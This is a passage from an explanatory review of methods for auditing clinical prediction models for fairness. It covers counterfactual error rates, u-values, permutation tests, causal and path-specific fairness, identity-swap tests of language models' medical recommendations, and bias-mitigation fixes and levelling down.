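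Since nobody knows what would have happened without the investigations, the team also compared the models with social workers' later decisions. If each model had flagged half of all calls, the standard model would have missed nearly 50% of the cases in which children were later placed outside the home, and the second model would have missed 27%. This supports the doubly robust results, as long as the social workers were good judges of risk.

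### Summarizing many groups

Six groups give auditors fifteen pairs to compare. Wastvedt and colleagues take the absolute difference in cFNR or cFPR for each pair, then report the average, maximum and variance of these differences. The table shows the results for two invented sets of FNRs.

| FNRs in four groups | Average | Maximum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 40% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.012 |
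| 20%, 27%, 33%, 40% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.003 |

The maximum is the same in both rows and the average is almost the same, but the variance is four times as high when one group differs from all the others. When there are many groups, the average can also be low even when one group has a problem, because most pairs do not include that group.

### What the u-value measures

The u-value compares an observed summary with a permutation reference, for which the analyst shuffles each patient's race, sex and other protected attributes as a set. For P shuffles and a tolerance δ,

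u = (number of shuffles in which observed summary − shuffled summary > δ) ÷ P

Suppose the observed average gap is 0.18 and the tolerance is 0.10. A shuffle counts towards the u-value if its average gap is below 0.08. If 930 of 1,000 shuffles meet that condition, the u-value is 0.93.

The u-value tests the hypothesis that unfairness exceeds the tolerance, so a low u-value is evidence that the model stays within the tolerance, though not that the gap is zero. An ordinary p-value tests the hypothesis that there is no gap, and a low one is evidence of a gap. Wastvedt and colleagues reversed the usual hypothesis to discourage "ethics washing", because a developer could present an ordinary test's failure to find a gap as proof of fairness.

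The u-value offers less protection than this suggests. A shuffled summary cannot be negative, so if the observed summary is at or below the tolerance, no shuffle can count and the u-value is zero, however few patients there are. Suppose two groups each have 25 untreated patients with the event, and all weights are equal. If the model misses 8 patients in one group and 6 in the other, the gap in miss rates is 8 percentage points, and the u-value at a tolerance of 10 points is zero. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −17 to 33 points.

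Small samples also lower the u-value when the observed gap is above the tolerance. Shuffling a small sample produces larger gaps by chance, so the observed gap exceeds fewer of them by the required margin. If the model misses 10 of 25 patients in one group and 6 of 25 in the other, the gap is 16 points and the u-value is about 0.24. With 2,500 patients per group and the same error rates, the u-value would be almost 1.

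Wastvedt and colleagues describe their test as equivalent to a non-inferiority test, which researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. In such trials, having too few patients normally makes the test harder to pass. Auditors can get the same safeguard by also checking that the whole confidence interval for the summary lies below the tolerance.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails near zero

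To calculate that interval, auditors need a different kind of bootstrap. The ordinary bootstrap assumes that estimates from resampled data vary around the original estimate the way the original estimate varies around the truth. Suppose two groups have identical error rates but differ by 3 points in the sample by chance. The true absolute gap is zero, so the original estimate can only be too high, but the resampled estimates fall on both sides of 3 points. The ordinary bootstrap therefore misjudges the uncertainty when a model is close to fair.

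Wastvedt and colleagues instead use a rescaled bootstrap, which draws smaller samples. These vary more, so the lower limit of zero affects them much as it would affect new samples from a fair model. The method then adjusts the results for the smaller sample size. They tried three ways of turning the results into 90% intervals. When the simulated model was nearly fair and the sample was small, only an adapted version of the "bootstrap t" interval contained the true value close to 90% of the time.

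### The COVID-19 study

Wastvedt and colleagues applied the whole method to a model that a large health system in the US Midwest used during the pandemic. The model estimated the risk of severe disease, meaning intensive care, mechanical ventilation or death. Staff used its scores to help decide whether to transfer patients to one of the system's dedicated COVID-19 hospitals.

The audit covered 3,519 adults who tested positive between October 2020 and December 2021. The treatment was transfer to a dedicated hospital, and the outcome was readmission or death within 30 days. The team flagged patients who scored at least 0.15, roughly the top fifth. They combined two age bands (under 55, and 55 or over) with three racial categories (White, Black and other) to make six groups. The propensity model used illnesses, medications, earlier emergency visits, laboratory results and vital signs. The team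 then excluded 19 patients with propensity scores above 0.7.

With a tolerance of 0.1, the u-values for the average and maximum gaps were large, so the test did not show that the model was within the tolerance. Most of the unfairness came from differences between older and younger patients, with smaller differences by race within each age band. Differences by age are hard to interpret because, as Pfohl and colleagues showed, error rates usually differ between groups with different distributions of risk, even for the best possible model.

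The u-value for the variance was low, which the paper interprets as a lack of unfairness on that measure. But a tolerance of 0.1 is much more lenient for the variance than for the other summaries. Suppose five of six groups have the same error rate and the sixth has a different one. The maximum reaches 0.1 when the sixth group differs by 10 percentage points, the average at 30 points, and the variance, as the paper defines it, only at 65 points. The paper's formula for estimating the variance has a smaller divisor, which would lower the 65 points to between 27 and 39, depending on whether the calculation counts each pair of groups once or twice. Auditors should therefore set a separate tolerance for each summary.

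The model predicted severe disease during the initial illness, but the audit checked it against later readmission or death. A patient who needed a ventilator, recovered and never came back would count as having had no event. Some apparent errors may therefore arise because the two outcomes differ.

Some groups were also too small for useful estimates. The confidence interval was very wide for younger patients in the "other" racial category, and the team could not calculate an interval for the cFNR for younger Black patients.

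Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, tried to solve this problem by rewriting a group's error rate as:

cFNR(a) = overall cFNR × (group's share of missed patients ÷ group's share of all patients who would have the event untreated)

If the overall cFNR is 20%, and a group makes up 5% of the patients who would have the event but 10% of those the model misses, the group's cFNR is 40%. Auditors can estimate these shares with models fitted to patients from every group, but they must assume that group membership adds no information about untreated risk once the recorded characteristics are known. This assumption could be wrong if one group has more undiagnosed illness, although the team's simulations suggest that the method tolerates some violations.

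They returned to the COVID-19 model with 3,649 patients in five racial and ethnic groups. The Black group had only 11 false negatives, and the new method made its confidence interval much narrower. American Indian and Alaska Native patients made up 1.5% of the total, or about 55 people. The older method had given this group an implausible cFNR of 100% and no interval. The new method gave a more reasonable estimate, but the interval ran from 0 to 100%.

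The team also tried data borrowing, which uses records of patients without risk scores to help estimate how group membership relates to other characteristics. They weighted the model built from these records according to how well it predicted group membership. They had 8,449 such patients, but the model received a weight of just 0.4%, so the improvement came almost entirely from the new formula and its extra assumption.

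### FairLogue's version

Souligne and Subbian call component 2 of FairLogue a "faithful translation" of this method from R to Python. Users can also turn on bootstrap resampling and data borrowing. The published glaucoma case uses only components 1 and 3, so it does not show how component 2 performs on real patient records.

The FairLogue paper describes component 2 as showing how predictions would differ if patients were randomly assigned other identities while their treatment and characteristics stayed the same. This is a counterfactual about group membership, which the paper's source, Wastvedt and colleagues, expressly rejects.

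The paper's printed formula for the counterfactual FPR also lacks the propensity weights:

cFPR = E[S(1 − Y)(1 − D)] ÷ E[(1 − Y)(1 − D)]

Here E stands for an average over patients. In the first example, this formula gives the correct 10% for group A. In group B, 20 of the 380 untreated patients without the event were flagged, so the formula gives 5.3% instead of 10%, and auditors would see a gap between the groups that does not exist.

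The formula may just be an abbreviation, since the paper mentions the inverse probability weighting in the original framework. Users can check by running component 2 on a small dataset with a known answer, such as the example above, or by comparing its results with those of the R code, which comes with a sample dataset.

Souligne and Subbian say that small u-values mean the disparities are consistent with chance, but that does not follow when the tolerance is above zero. With 25,000 relevant patients in each of two groups, chance would almost never produce a gap of 9 points, yet at a tolerance of 10 points the u-value would still be zero.

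## Testing whether predictions depend on group membership

Component 2 of FairLogue requires data on which patients received a treatment, but many models aren't tied to a single treatment. Souligne and Subbian wrote component 3 for these cases. It keeps the u-value, the share of label shuffles that the observed gap exceeds by more than the tolerance, but treats group membership itself as what could have been different. The aim is to test whether a gap depends on patients' race and sex or on something else. Causal diagrams and edited chatbot prompts have the same aim, and each method can miss a real problem in a different way.

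### How FairLogue's third component works

Component 3 takes a fitted model and leaves it unchanged. An outcome model then imputes, or fills in, each patient's probability of having the outcome, and the toolkit calculates error rates from these probabilities. With S for the flag (1 or 0) and μ for the imputed probability, the false negative rate (FNR) takes this form:

imputed FNR = Σ(1 − S)μ ÷ Σμ

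The paper doesn't make clear whether the sums cover only each group's own patients or all patients, with their group changed in the outcome model. Either way, the toolkit then summarizes the gaps and compares them with those from shuffled labels, as in component 2.

This is the single-robust mode, which relies on the outcome model alone. The doubly robust mode also uses recorded outcomes to correct that model's errors. Souligne and Subbian say people usually cannot change their group, so users should treat the u-values as diagnostics of the model, not as causal effects.

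### The glaucoma u-values

Souligne and Subbian ran component 3 on their glaucoma surgery model in single-robust mode, with 200 shuffles and a tolerance of 0.1. The u-values were close to zero for all the summaries. Souligne and Subbian conclude that the gaps were consistent with chance and that, among patients with the same covariates (other recorded characteristics), every group was equally likely to get a correct prediction.

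They also warn that when group membership and the outcome are only weakly related, u-values tend towards zero whether or not the model is fair. In that case, they advise users to rely more on the error rates from component 1.

The recorded error rates allow a rough check of the conclusion. The gap in true positive rate (TPR) was 0.33, against about 0.17 expected by chance. A shuffle counts towards the u-value if its gap is more than 0.10 below the observed one, which means below 0.23. If 18.7% of the test patients in each group had surgery, as in the whole cohort, and each group's shuffled TPR varies normally with a standard error of about 8 percentage points, the gap between the highest and lowest of the four TPRs would be below 0.23 in about 80% of shuffles. A plain shuffle of the recorded outcomes would therefore give a u-value of about 0.8.

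The same assumptions give estimates for the other summaries:

| Summary across the four groups | Value in recorded outcomes | Estimated u-value |
|---|---|---|
| Largest TPR gap | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| Average TPR gap | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Variance of TPR gaps | 0.01 | 0 |
| Largest false positive rate (FPR) gap | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Average FPR gap | 0.09 | 0 |
| Variance of FPR gaps | below 0.01 | 0 |

Three of the six are automatically zero because the observed value is below the tolerance. The estimate for the largest true positive rate (TPR) gap, the summary that matters here, is far from the reported result.

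The 18.7% assumption is only approximate, since it implies a gap in flag rates of 0.14 and the paper reports 0.20. But no plausible correction would bring the estimate near zero. The u-value would fall below 0.05 only if each group contained just two or three surgeries, and the test set probably contained more than a hundred.

### What imputed outcomes can hide

The most likely explanation is that component 3 calculated its error rates without using the recorded outcomes. Suppose groups A and B each have 200 patients, 50 of whom have the outcome, and a model flags 100 patients in each group. The flags predict the outcome well in group A but no better than chance in group B.

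| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes among 100 flagged patients | 40 | 25 |
| Recorded outcomes among 100 unflagged patients | 10 | 25 |
| Recorded FNR | 20% | 50% |
| Imputed outcomes among flagged patients | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Imputed outcomes among unflagged patients | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Imputed FNR | 35% | 35% |

The imputed figures come from an outcome model fitted to both groups together, which averages their patterns and so removes the 30-point gap. To preserve the gap, the model would need an interaction term, which lets the relationship between a patient's characteristics and the outcome differ by group. Adding group membership only as an ordinary predictor in a logistic regression would not preserve it, because the two groups have the same overall outcome rate and the coefficient for group membership would be zero.

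In this example group and outcome are completely unrelated, the situation Souligne and Subbian warn about. Yet a plain shuffle of the recorded outcomes would give a u-value of about 0.96, so the weak relationship hides the gap only when outcomes are also imputed.

The doubly robust mode should recover the recorded rates of 20% and 50% here if it correctly estimates each patient's probability of belonging to each group. Souligne and Subbian recommend running both modes and suggest that a large disagreement between them may mean that group and outcome are independent. It can also mean that the outcome model has missed a real difference in errors, as in the table. Their published glaucoma result uses only the single-robust mode.

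A different threshold could also have contributed. Component 3 has an option to choose the threshold that maximizes sensitivity plus specificity, so the two components may have flagged different patients. Users can check by printing component 3's error rates for each group beside those from component 1. If the gap between groups is 33 points in one component and close to zero in the other, the u-value reflects the outcome model more than the patients.

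### Why a shuffle does not hold covariates fixed

Randomly shuffling the race and sex labels gives every group roughly the same mix of characteristics, which the real groups did not have. If the observed gap is larger than the shuffled ones, it could be due to group membership or to any characteristic associated with it. "Conditional on covariates" suggests a comparison between patients who are alike except for race and sex. Shuffling does not make that comparison, so any adjustment for covariates in component 3 has to come from the outcome model.

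*The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) explains why an unrestricted shuffle cannot test whether two variables are related once a third is known. The usual remedy is to shuffle labels only among patients with the same value of the third variable.

In the invented readmission data, which have a 20-point TPR gap and only two possible scores, the u-value depends heavily on the type of shuffle. With an unrestricted shuffle and a tolerance of 10 points, it is about 0.99. If the analyst shuffles only among patients with the same score, group A still has twice as many high scores as group B in every shuffle, so the shuffled gap stays near 20 points and the u-value is close to zero. An auditor could report either number as "the u-value". The unrestricted shuffle shows that the error rates differ, and the restricted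 shuffle shows that the difference in scores accounts for this.

Restricted shuffling is impractical with the 56 predictors in the glaucoma model, because hardly any two patients would match on all of them. Berrett and colleagues instead estimate how likely each label is for each patient, given the patient's characteristics, and favor shuffles that give patients labels they are likely to have. They prove that small errors in this estimate only slightly increase the rate of false alarms. They also cite a proof by Shah and Peters that, for continuous data, no test of this kind can work without such knowledge, because it cannot control false alarms in every case and still detect a real dependence more often than guessing would.

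Unrestricted shuffles can also produce too many false alarms when outcome rates differ between groups. In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) simulated two groups of 200 people. The outcome occurred in 80% of one group and 20% of the other, and the classifier's false negative rate was 10% in both. A test at the 5% level should have produced a false alarm in 5% of simulations, but the unrestricted shuffle produced one in 12.2%.

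The false alarms occur because shuffling changes how many people in each group had the outcome, from about 160 and 40 in the real groups to about 100 in each shuffled group. The real gap therefore had a standard error of 5.3 points, compared with 4.2 for the shuffled gaps. DiCiccio and colleagues correct this by dividing each gap by its own standard error before comparing them, which lowered the false alarm rate to 4.9%. They also tested FairTest, an open package that shuffles labels to check whether a protected attribute is correlated with a model's errors. In simulated data with no correlation, FairTest reported a correlation 75% of the time, compared with 4% for their corrected version.

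### Counterfactual fairness

Shuffling cannot test counterfactual fairness, which concerns one patient's prediction in another group. Kusner and colleagues write the condition as follows for a person with characteristics x in group a, and for every possible prediction y and other group a′, where Ŷ is the model's prediction:

P(Ŷ with group set to a = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ with group set to a′ = y | x, a)

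Everything that group membership causes changes along with it, and only what it does not cause stays fixed. Auditors therefore need a causal diagram and an equation for each arrow in it. Here is an invented one for readmission:

```
Group → Clinic visits ← Severity of illness → Readmission
```

Suppose patients make one clinic visit a year for each point on a severity scale, but poor access costs group B patients two visits. Severity itself does not depend on group. A group B patient made three visits last year. Kusner and colleagues follow the standard method for such questions, which has three steps:

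1. Abduction: work back from the evidence to what it implies about unrecorded factors. Three visits in group B imply a severity of 5.
2. Action: set the patient's group to A.
3. Prediction: recalculate what follows. The patient would have made five visits.

A model that predicts a readmission risk of 5% per visit gives this patient 15%, but would have given the same patient 25% in group A. The model is unfair by this definition, even though it never uses group membership. A second model adds two visits for anyone in group B before multiplying by 5%, so it predicts 25% in both cases and is fair by the same definition.

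An auditor who changed only the group field would reach the opposite conclusion, because the first model's prediction would stay the same and the second model's would drop from 25% to 15%. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with an example from car insurance. If drivers of one race prefer red cars but are no more likely to crash, an insurer that ignores race but charges more for red cars overcharges those drivers.

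A model satisfies the definition if it uses only variables that group membership does not affect. *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* (Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues, 2026) rejects this approach for health records because group membership could influence most clinical variables.

The conclusion also depends on equations that auditors cannot fully check. Group B might make fewer visits because its patients have poor access to care or because they are healthier. If they are healthier, adding two visits would overstate their risk. Complete readmission records could help auditors distinguish between these explanations, but poor access may affect those records too.

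The definition may also not suit decisions about care. Kusner and colleagues discuss a loan applicant whose group membership raises the risk of default, for example through discrimination by employers. The definition rules out even a perfect prediction of default as unfair. The case for this is strong when a prediction leads to a penalty. But if bad housing makes group B's patients sicker, a counterfactually fair readmission model would have to ignore that extra illness, and the patients would get fewer calls than they need.

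Software can do the calculation once somebody supplies the causal diagram. *CausalFairnessInAction* (Mahajan, 2025) presents a Python package that fits the equations, simulates each person in both groups and compares the predictions. In a law school dataset, the predicted average grade was 0.978 higher for White students than for Black students, and the package attributed the whole difference to race, either directly or through test scores and earlier grades. Yet its measure of counterfactual fairness was 0.001, and Mahajan concludes that the model is fair to individuals though not to groups. These results appear to contradict each other, because if race causes the whole difference, changing a Black student's race should raise the prediction by about 0.98 on average.

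### Separating direct and indirect effects

A hospital may object to a model that responds to race itself, but accept one that responds to kidney function, even if kidney function differs by race. Path-specific fairness separates these cases. Kashyap and colleagues use a general diagram that sorts all variables into four sets: the protected attribute, the outcome, the mediators through which the attribute acts, and confounders that are associated with it for other reasons. The difference between groups then has three parts:

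- The direct effect is the change from switching the attribute while the mediators keep their values.
- The indirect effect is the change from giving patients the mediators typical of the other group.
- The spurious effect comes from the confounders.

They assign variables by type to avoid drawing a new diagram for each disease. They treat the clinical record as the mediators. The confounders are other demographic variables, health at the start of the visit where known, and the number of visits per year, which is a proxy for access to care and trust in it. This method relies on the strong assumption that a variable's type determines its role. In the readmission diagram above, group membership affects the number of visits, so visits would be a mediator and not a confounder.

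In the pipeline, the team defines the task and variables, estimates the three effects in the records, trains an ordinary model, decides which effects to reduce, and tries fixes. The effects are hard to estimate because clinical records have so many variables. In simulations with known answers, the estimates of direct and indirect effects had large errors once there were 500 or more mediators. Keeping only the mediators that most strongly predicted the outcome worked best.

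The team studied patients at risk of one of four diseases. The data for heart attack, lupus and type 2 diabetes came from the records of about 5.3 million patients at a New York medical center, and the data for schizophrenia came from Medicaid claims for 25 million people in 11 states. The table gives the effects in percentage points, first on recorded diagnoses and then on the model's flags. A positive direct effect means that being male, or Black, makes a diagnosis or flag more likely.

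| Disease | Comparison | Direct effect, records → model | Indirect effect, records → model | Spurious effect, records → model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Men and women | 0.3 → 7.3 | 0.8 → 15.3 | −0.1 → −0.5 |
| Lupus | Men and women | −0.2 → −3.8 | 0.0 → −1.2 | 0.0 → −0.2 |
| Type 2 diabetes | Black and White patients | 1.4 → 3.3 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 0.2 → 0.3 |
| Schizophrenia | Black and White patients | 1.8 → 12.0 | 1.7 → 1.5 | −1.6 → −6.9 |

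Kashyap and colleagues conclude that models not trained for fairness add unfairness beyond what is already in the records. Their clearest example is schizophrenia, which clinicians are known to overdiagnose in Black patients. The direct effect of race is more than six times as large in the model's predictions as in the records.

Part of the increase may arise because the effects in the records are measured on diagnoses, which may be rare, while those in the model are measured on flags. The team chose a threshold that balances sensitivity and specificity, which can flag many more patients than will develop the disease. If 1% of women and 2% of men have a heart attack, and the model flags 20% of women and 40% of men, the difference grows from 1 percentage point to 20, although the ratio is the same.

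The estimated direct effects may also include some indirect ones. The team trained versions of the models without race or sex as inputs. These models cannot respond directly to sex, so the direct effect of sex should be zero, but the estimate was above 5 points for heart attack and −8.9 points for lupus. One possible reason is that the estimates adjust for only some of the mediators, so any influence of sex through the others is counted as direct.

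The direction of the indirect effects also needs checking. The paper codes sex the same way for both diseases, yet it interprets both a positive indirect effect for heart attack and a negative one for lupus to mean that records typical of men make a diagnosis more likely. A hospital that acted on an effect with the wrong sign could make a gap worse.

No fix worked best in every case. For schizophrenia, selecting variables for both accuracy and similarity between groups removed the direct effect and barely changed the AUROC, from 0.759 to 0.758. For heart attack, cutting the indirect effect from 15.3 points to 2.7 lowered the AUROC from 0.812 to 0.695.

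### Can race or sex change while everything else stays fixed?

Some critics reject the idea of an "effect of race" on a prediction. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the counterfactual model of discrimination is wrong. That model treats race like a drug given to one of two otherwise identical people. Her objection would hold even if researchers could assign race in an experiment, so it goes further than the common complaint that they can't.

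In her view, race is partly made up of social relations, including a person's neighborhood, schooling and treatment by institutions. An analyst who holds all of these constant and changes only "race" has very little left to change except skin color. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, extends the argument to causal diagrams and rejects the assumption that sex can be one node with separate arrows to everything else. For instance, it is hard to say what it would mean to change a patient's sex to male in a clinical record while keeping her two pregnancies.

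Kohler-Hausmann adds that the word "discrimination" both describes an action and condemns it. Identifying discrimination requires an account of what the category means in society and a moral theory of what is fair, and we cannot get either from a measured difference.

The argument applies to some methods more than others. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) says that counterfactual fairness assumes a person's other features stay the same. That is true of tests that change only the race field. But Kusner and colleagues also let every feature that race affects change, so their definition needs only some features that race does not affect. Critics who think race shapes nearly everything in a person's life find even that assumption too strong.

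*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends causal models on the grounds that they make explicit the assumptions behind any idea of fairness. A clinician who thinks an arrow in the causal diagram is wrong can at least point to it. This is a good reason to draw the diagram, but the diagram may still be wrong.

Others study the effect of perceived race. An experimenter can, for example, change whether a referral letter says "Black" and observe what the doctor does. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in causal research, and note that researchers commonly equate the effect with discrimination in the legal sense of disparate treatment. They warn that whether the two are equivalent matters a great deal, because such studies can establish or discredit claims in court.

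Path-specific methods try to account for social context by tracing the effects of race through housing, schooling or care. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) objects that the analyst still changes race at the start of a diagram and follows the effects, though it grants that the approach might seem to address social context in theory. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes an alternative from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, called constitutive models, which set out the practices and beliefs that make up a category. These models could help auditors explain why a gap is unjust, but auditors can't use them to calculate its size.

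In an audit, the objection is strongest against claims about causes. A hospital can leave open what race is and still find that its model misses more Black patients who return, but it needs a position on that question before it tells a committee that "race accounts for 12 points" of a difference.

### Swapping identity in a language model's prompt

A language model that reads a case and recommends care can respond to any word in it. Auditors can write several versions of the same case, changing only the words that identify the patient's group, and compare the model's answers. Social scientists use a similar method when they send employers matched job applications under different names. The test needs no causal diagram because the auditor can change the words directly. It measures the effect of stated identity, which is similar to the effect of a patient's perceived race on a doctor.

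Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *LangFair*, present an open Python package that includes this test. The package finds words for race or gender in a hospital's own prompts, replaces them to create matched versions, and collects the model's replies. It then compares the replies in two ways:

- Similarity measures score how alike two replies are. Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of their meaning, while ROUGE-L and BLEU compare their wording. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that the replies share in the same order, and BLEU counts shared short phrases.
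- Sentiment measures compare how positive or negative the replies are. The strict version compares the whole distribution of sentiment scores between groups. The weak version compares the share of replies above a cut-off, so 42% negative replies for one group and 30% for another give a difference of 0.12.

These measures suit chatbots that write letters or summaries, but they can miss important differences between clinical recommendations. For example, "The first test was normal, so I would now admit the patient" shares 11 of its 12 words with the same sentence using "discharge" instead of "admit". The two sentences have a ROUGE-L score of 0.92, although they recommend opposite decisions. For clinical uses, auditors should extract the decision from each reply and compare the decisions.

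In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. Each case had 32 versions with the same clinical details. One version did not state the patient's identity, and the other 31 each labeled the patient as a member of a particular group. The team analyzed more than 1.7 million outputs, comparing them with physicians' judgments and with the responses to the unlabeled version.

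The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as the physicians considered appropriate. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labeled as high-income, while often recommending basic tests or none for those labeled as low- or middle-income. The main differences remained after correction for multiple comparisons.

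Because the clinical facts were held constant, this is strong evidence that the labels changed those models' recommendations. It is weaker evidence about care today, because newer models have replaced the ones in the study and no patient was treated based on these recommendations. A hospital would have to repeat the test on its own model and prompts.

Sometimes the answer should change with the patient's group. A woman with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test that a man does not, so clinicians have to decide in advance which differences are justified. Language models can also give different answers to an identical prompt, so auditors should run each version several times and check whether answers differ more between versions than between repeated runs of the same version.

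An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because a model can give the same answer with or without the word "Black" and still respond to a name, an address, a type of insurance or a clinician's dismissive tone. Real notes combine these cues, and a test that changes one word leaves the rest in place. A model could also learn to avoid biased answers more reliably when a prompt states a patient's race than when the prompt only implies it.

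The test also does not measure accuracy. Suppose a model recognizes heart attacks from the symptoms most common in men. If an auditor changes "man" to "woman" in a case with those symptoms, the model gives the correct answer both times. It may still miss heart attacks in many women whose symptoms are different. To find that gap, auditors need to compare each group's error rates on real cases with known outcomes.

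### Comparing the checks

| Check | Question it addresses | Main assumptions | What a null result does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment counterfactual (FairLogue component 2) | Would error rates differ between groups if nobody had been treated? | The records contain every reason for treatment that also affects the outcome, and every kind of patient had some chance of going untreated | That the recorded outcome reflects patients' needs |
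| Unrestricted shuffle, recorded outcomes | Is the gap larger than random grouping would produce? | Outcome rates are similar across groups, or the analyst divides each gap by its standard error | That error rates are equal, since the sample may be too small to tell |
| Restricted or weighted shuffle | Does a gap remain among patients with similar characteristics? | The analyst has chosen the right characteristics and knows roughly how they relate to group | That the characteristics are themselves free of bias |
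| FairLogue component 3, single-robust mode | Do error rates differ between groups when a model supplies the outcomes? | The outcome model captures how risk differs between groups | That the model makes equal errors on recorded outcomes |
| Counterfactual fairness | Would this patient's prediction differ in another group, along with everything that membership causes? | The causal diagram and its equations are correct | That predictions are accurate or that care matches need |
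| Path-specific effects | How much of a difference is direct, and how much runs through the clinical record or confounders? | The analyst has sorted the variables correctly and can estimate effects with many mediators | That paths outside the analysis are harmless |
| Identity swap in a prompt | Does the stated identity change the model's answer? | Only the identity changes, and repeated runs separate its effect from random variation | That the model ignores indirect cues or is equally accurate for real patients in each group |

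## Trying fixes and checking that they work

When an audit finds a gap, many toolkits let developers try to close it by changing the training data, the training procedure or the threshold. But when *FairSelect* tested fixes on models that predict stroke, about three quarters of the attempts failed to narrow the gap. Some fixes that narrow a gap also leave one group of patients worse off.

### Three fixes, step by step

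Reweighting changes how much each patient counts in training so that the outcome becomes equally common in every group. A patient's weight is the number of patients who would share their group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the number who actually do. In the invented readmission data, 500 of the 2,000 patients were readmitted, so the expected number in each group of 1,000 is 250.

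| | Actual patients | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, returned | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Group A, did not return | 700 | 750 | 1.07 |
| Group B, returned | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Group B, did not return | 800 | 750 | 0.94 |

The developers then train the model as usual on the weighted data. If the model can tell the groups apart, group B's two scores rise from 60% and 10% to 67% and 13%, while group A's fall to 54% and 8%. No score crosses the 25% threshold, so nurses would call the same patients and the 20-point TPR gap would remain. Reweighting can change decisions only for patients whose scores are near the threshold. The scores would also no longer match the patients' real risks.

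A fairness constraint makes training trade accuracy against the gap. In a simple version, training minimizes the error rate plus a penalty of λ times the gap. Suppose the options are model 1, with an error rate of 19% and a TPR gap of 20 points, and model 2, with an error rate of 21% and a gap of 4 points. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.210 and 0.214, so training selects model 1. With λ = 0.2, they are 0.230 and 0.218, so it selects model 2.

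Exponentiated gradient reduction, which FairSelect and Fairlearn both offer, retrains the model over many rounds and raises the penalty while the gap between groups exceeds a set limit. The result is a randomized classifier (Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi, 2026, *FAIR-CARE*). If the limit is 10 points, for example, the classifier could use model 1 for a random 37.5% of patients and model 2 for the rest. Two patients with identical records might then get different predictions, which a hospital could find hard to explain to them.

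The third fix leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own threshold. Fairlearn's threshold optimizer searches for the best-performing set of thresholds that meets the chosen fairness condition. If no set meets it exactly, the optimizer flags some patients at random. The readmission model would need this randomization because it gives only two scores. To equalize the TPR, the hospital could skip calls to a random quarter of group A's flagged patients, or call a random half of group B's low-scoring patients.

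| Per 1,000 patients in each group | TPR (A, B) | Calls (A, B) | Returning patients missed (A, B) | Overall accuracy | Net benefit (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 80%, 60% | 400, 200 | 60, 80 | 81% | 187, 93 |
| Fewer calls in group A | 60%, 60% | 300, 200 | 120, 80 | 80% | 140, 93 |
| More calls in group B | 80%, 80% | 400, 600 | 60, 40 | 65% | 187, 13 |

An optimizer that maximizes accuracy would close the TPR gap by skipping calls in group A, which adds 20 errors, rather than by making extra calls in group B, which would add 320. Sixty more returning patients in group A would go without a call, and no additional patients in group B would get one.

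### When a gap closes because one group does worse

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They trace it to the usual way of choosing a model, which is to require equality and then keep as much accuracy as possible. Changing the model's least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least. Changing these in both groups, upwards in one and downwards in the other, therefore loses less accuracy than raising the worse-served group all the way to the other's level.

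Researchers ran tutorial code from Fairlearn and AIF360 on income and credit data, and in both cases the fix raised one group's rate and lowered the other's. They do not blame the toolkits, since any team that selects models for both equality and accuracy would tend to get the same result. Some fixes, such as reject option classification, do this by design. Among the patients nearest the threshold, it gives the favorable prediction to those in the disadvantaged group and withholds it from the rest.

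A loss for one group sometimes comes with a gain for another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight fixes on 44 prediction tasks using tabular data, including one healthcare dataset. Depending on the fix, the TPR rose substantially for disadvantaged groups in 22% to 88% of tasks, and fell substantially for advantaged groups in 25% to 63%. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable if a care program has a fixed number of places, but a hospital that can phone everyone above a threshold doesn't have that constraint.

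The size of the gap alone does not show any of this. *OxEnsemble* (2025) points out that a model that gives everyone the same prediction trivially satisfies equal opportunity. Auditors should therefore report each group's TPR and false positive rate before and after the fix, for the same patients, and count the patients who were correctly flagged before the fix but not after it. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) sets a pass criterion that no group's error may be higher than in the original model. Skipping calls in group A, as in the table above, would fail this criterion.

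Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. A minimum TPR of 80% would protect group A, but in group B it would take 400 extra calls to reach 40 more returning patients. Chen and colleagues applied a leading fix to the disadvantaged group only. This kept the other group's benefits and raised the overall share of people selected by just 0.01 compared with applying it to everyone. The result is promising, but a hospital would have to find staff for the extra patients.

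### What FairSelect found

The FairSelect team first tested its fixes on synthetic data modeled on glaucoma patients. Each dataset contained a problem that one of the fixes was meant to solve. For example, one dataset had very few patients with the outcome in some groups, a problem SMOTE is meant to address by creating artificial patients interpolated between real ones. Another had wrong outcome labels near the decision boundary, which "local massaging" is meant to correct by changing the labels of borderline patients.

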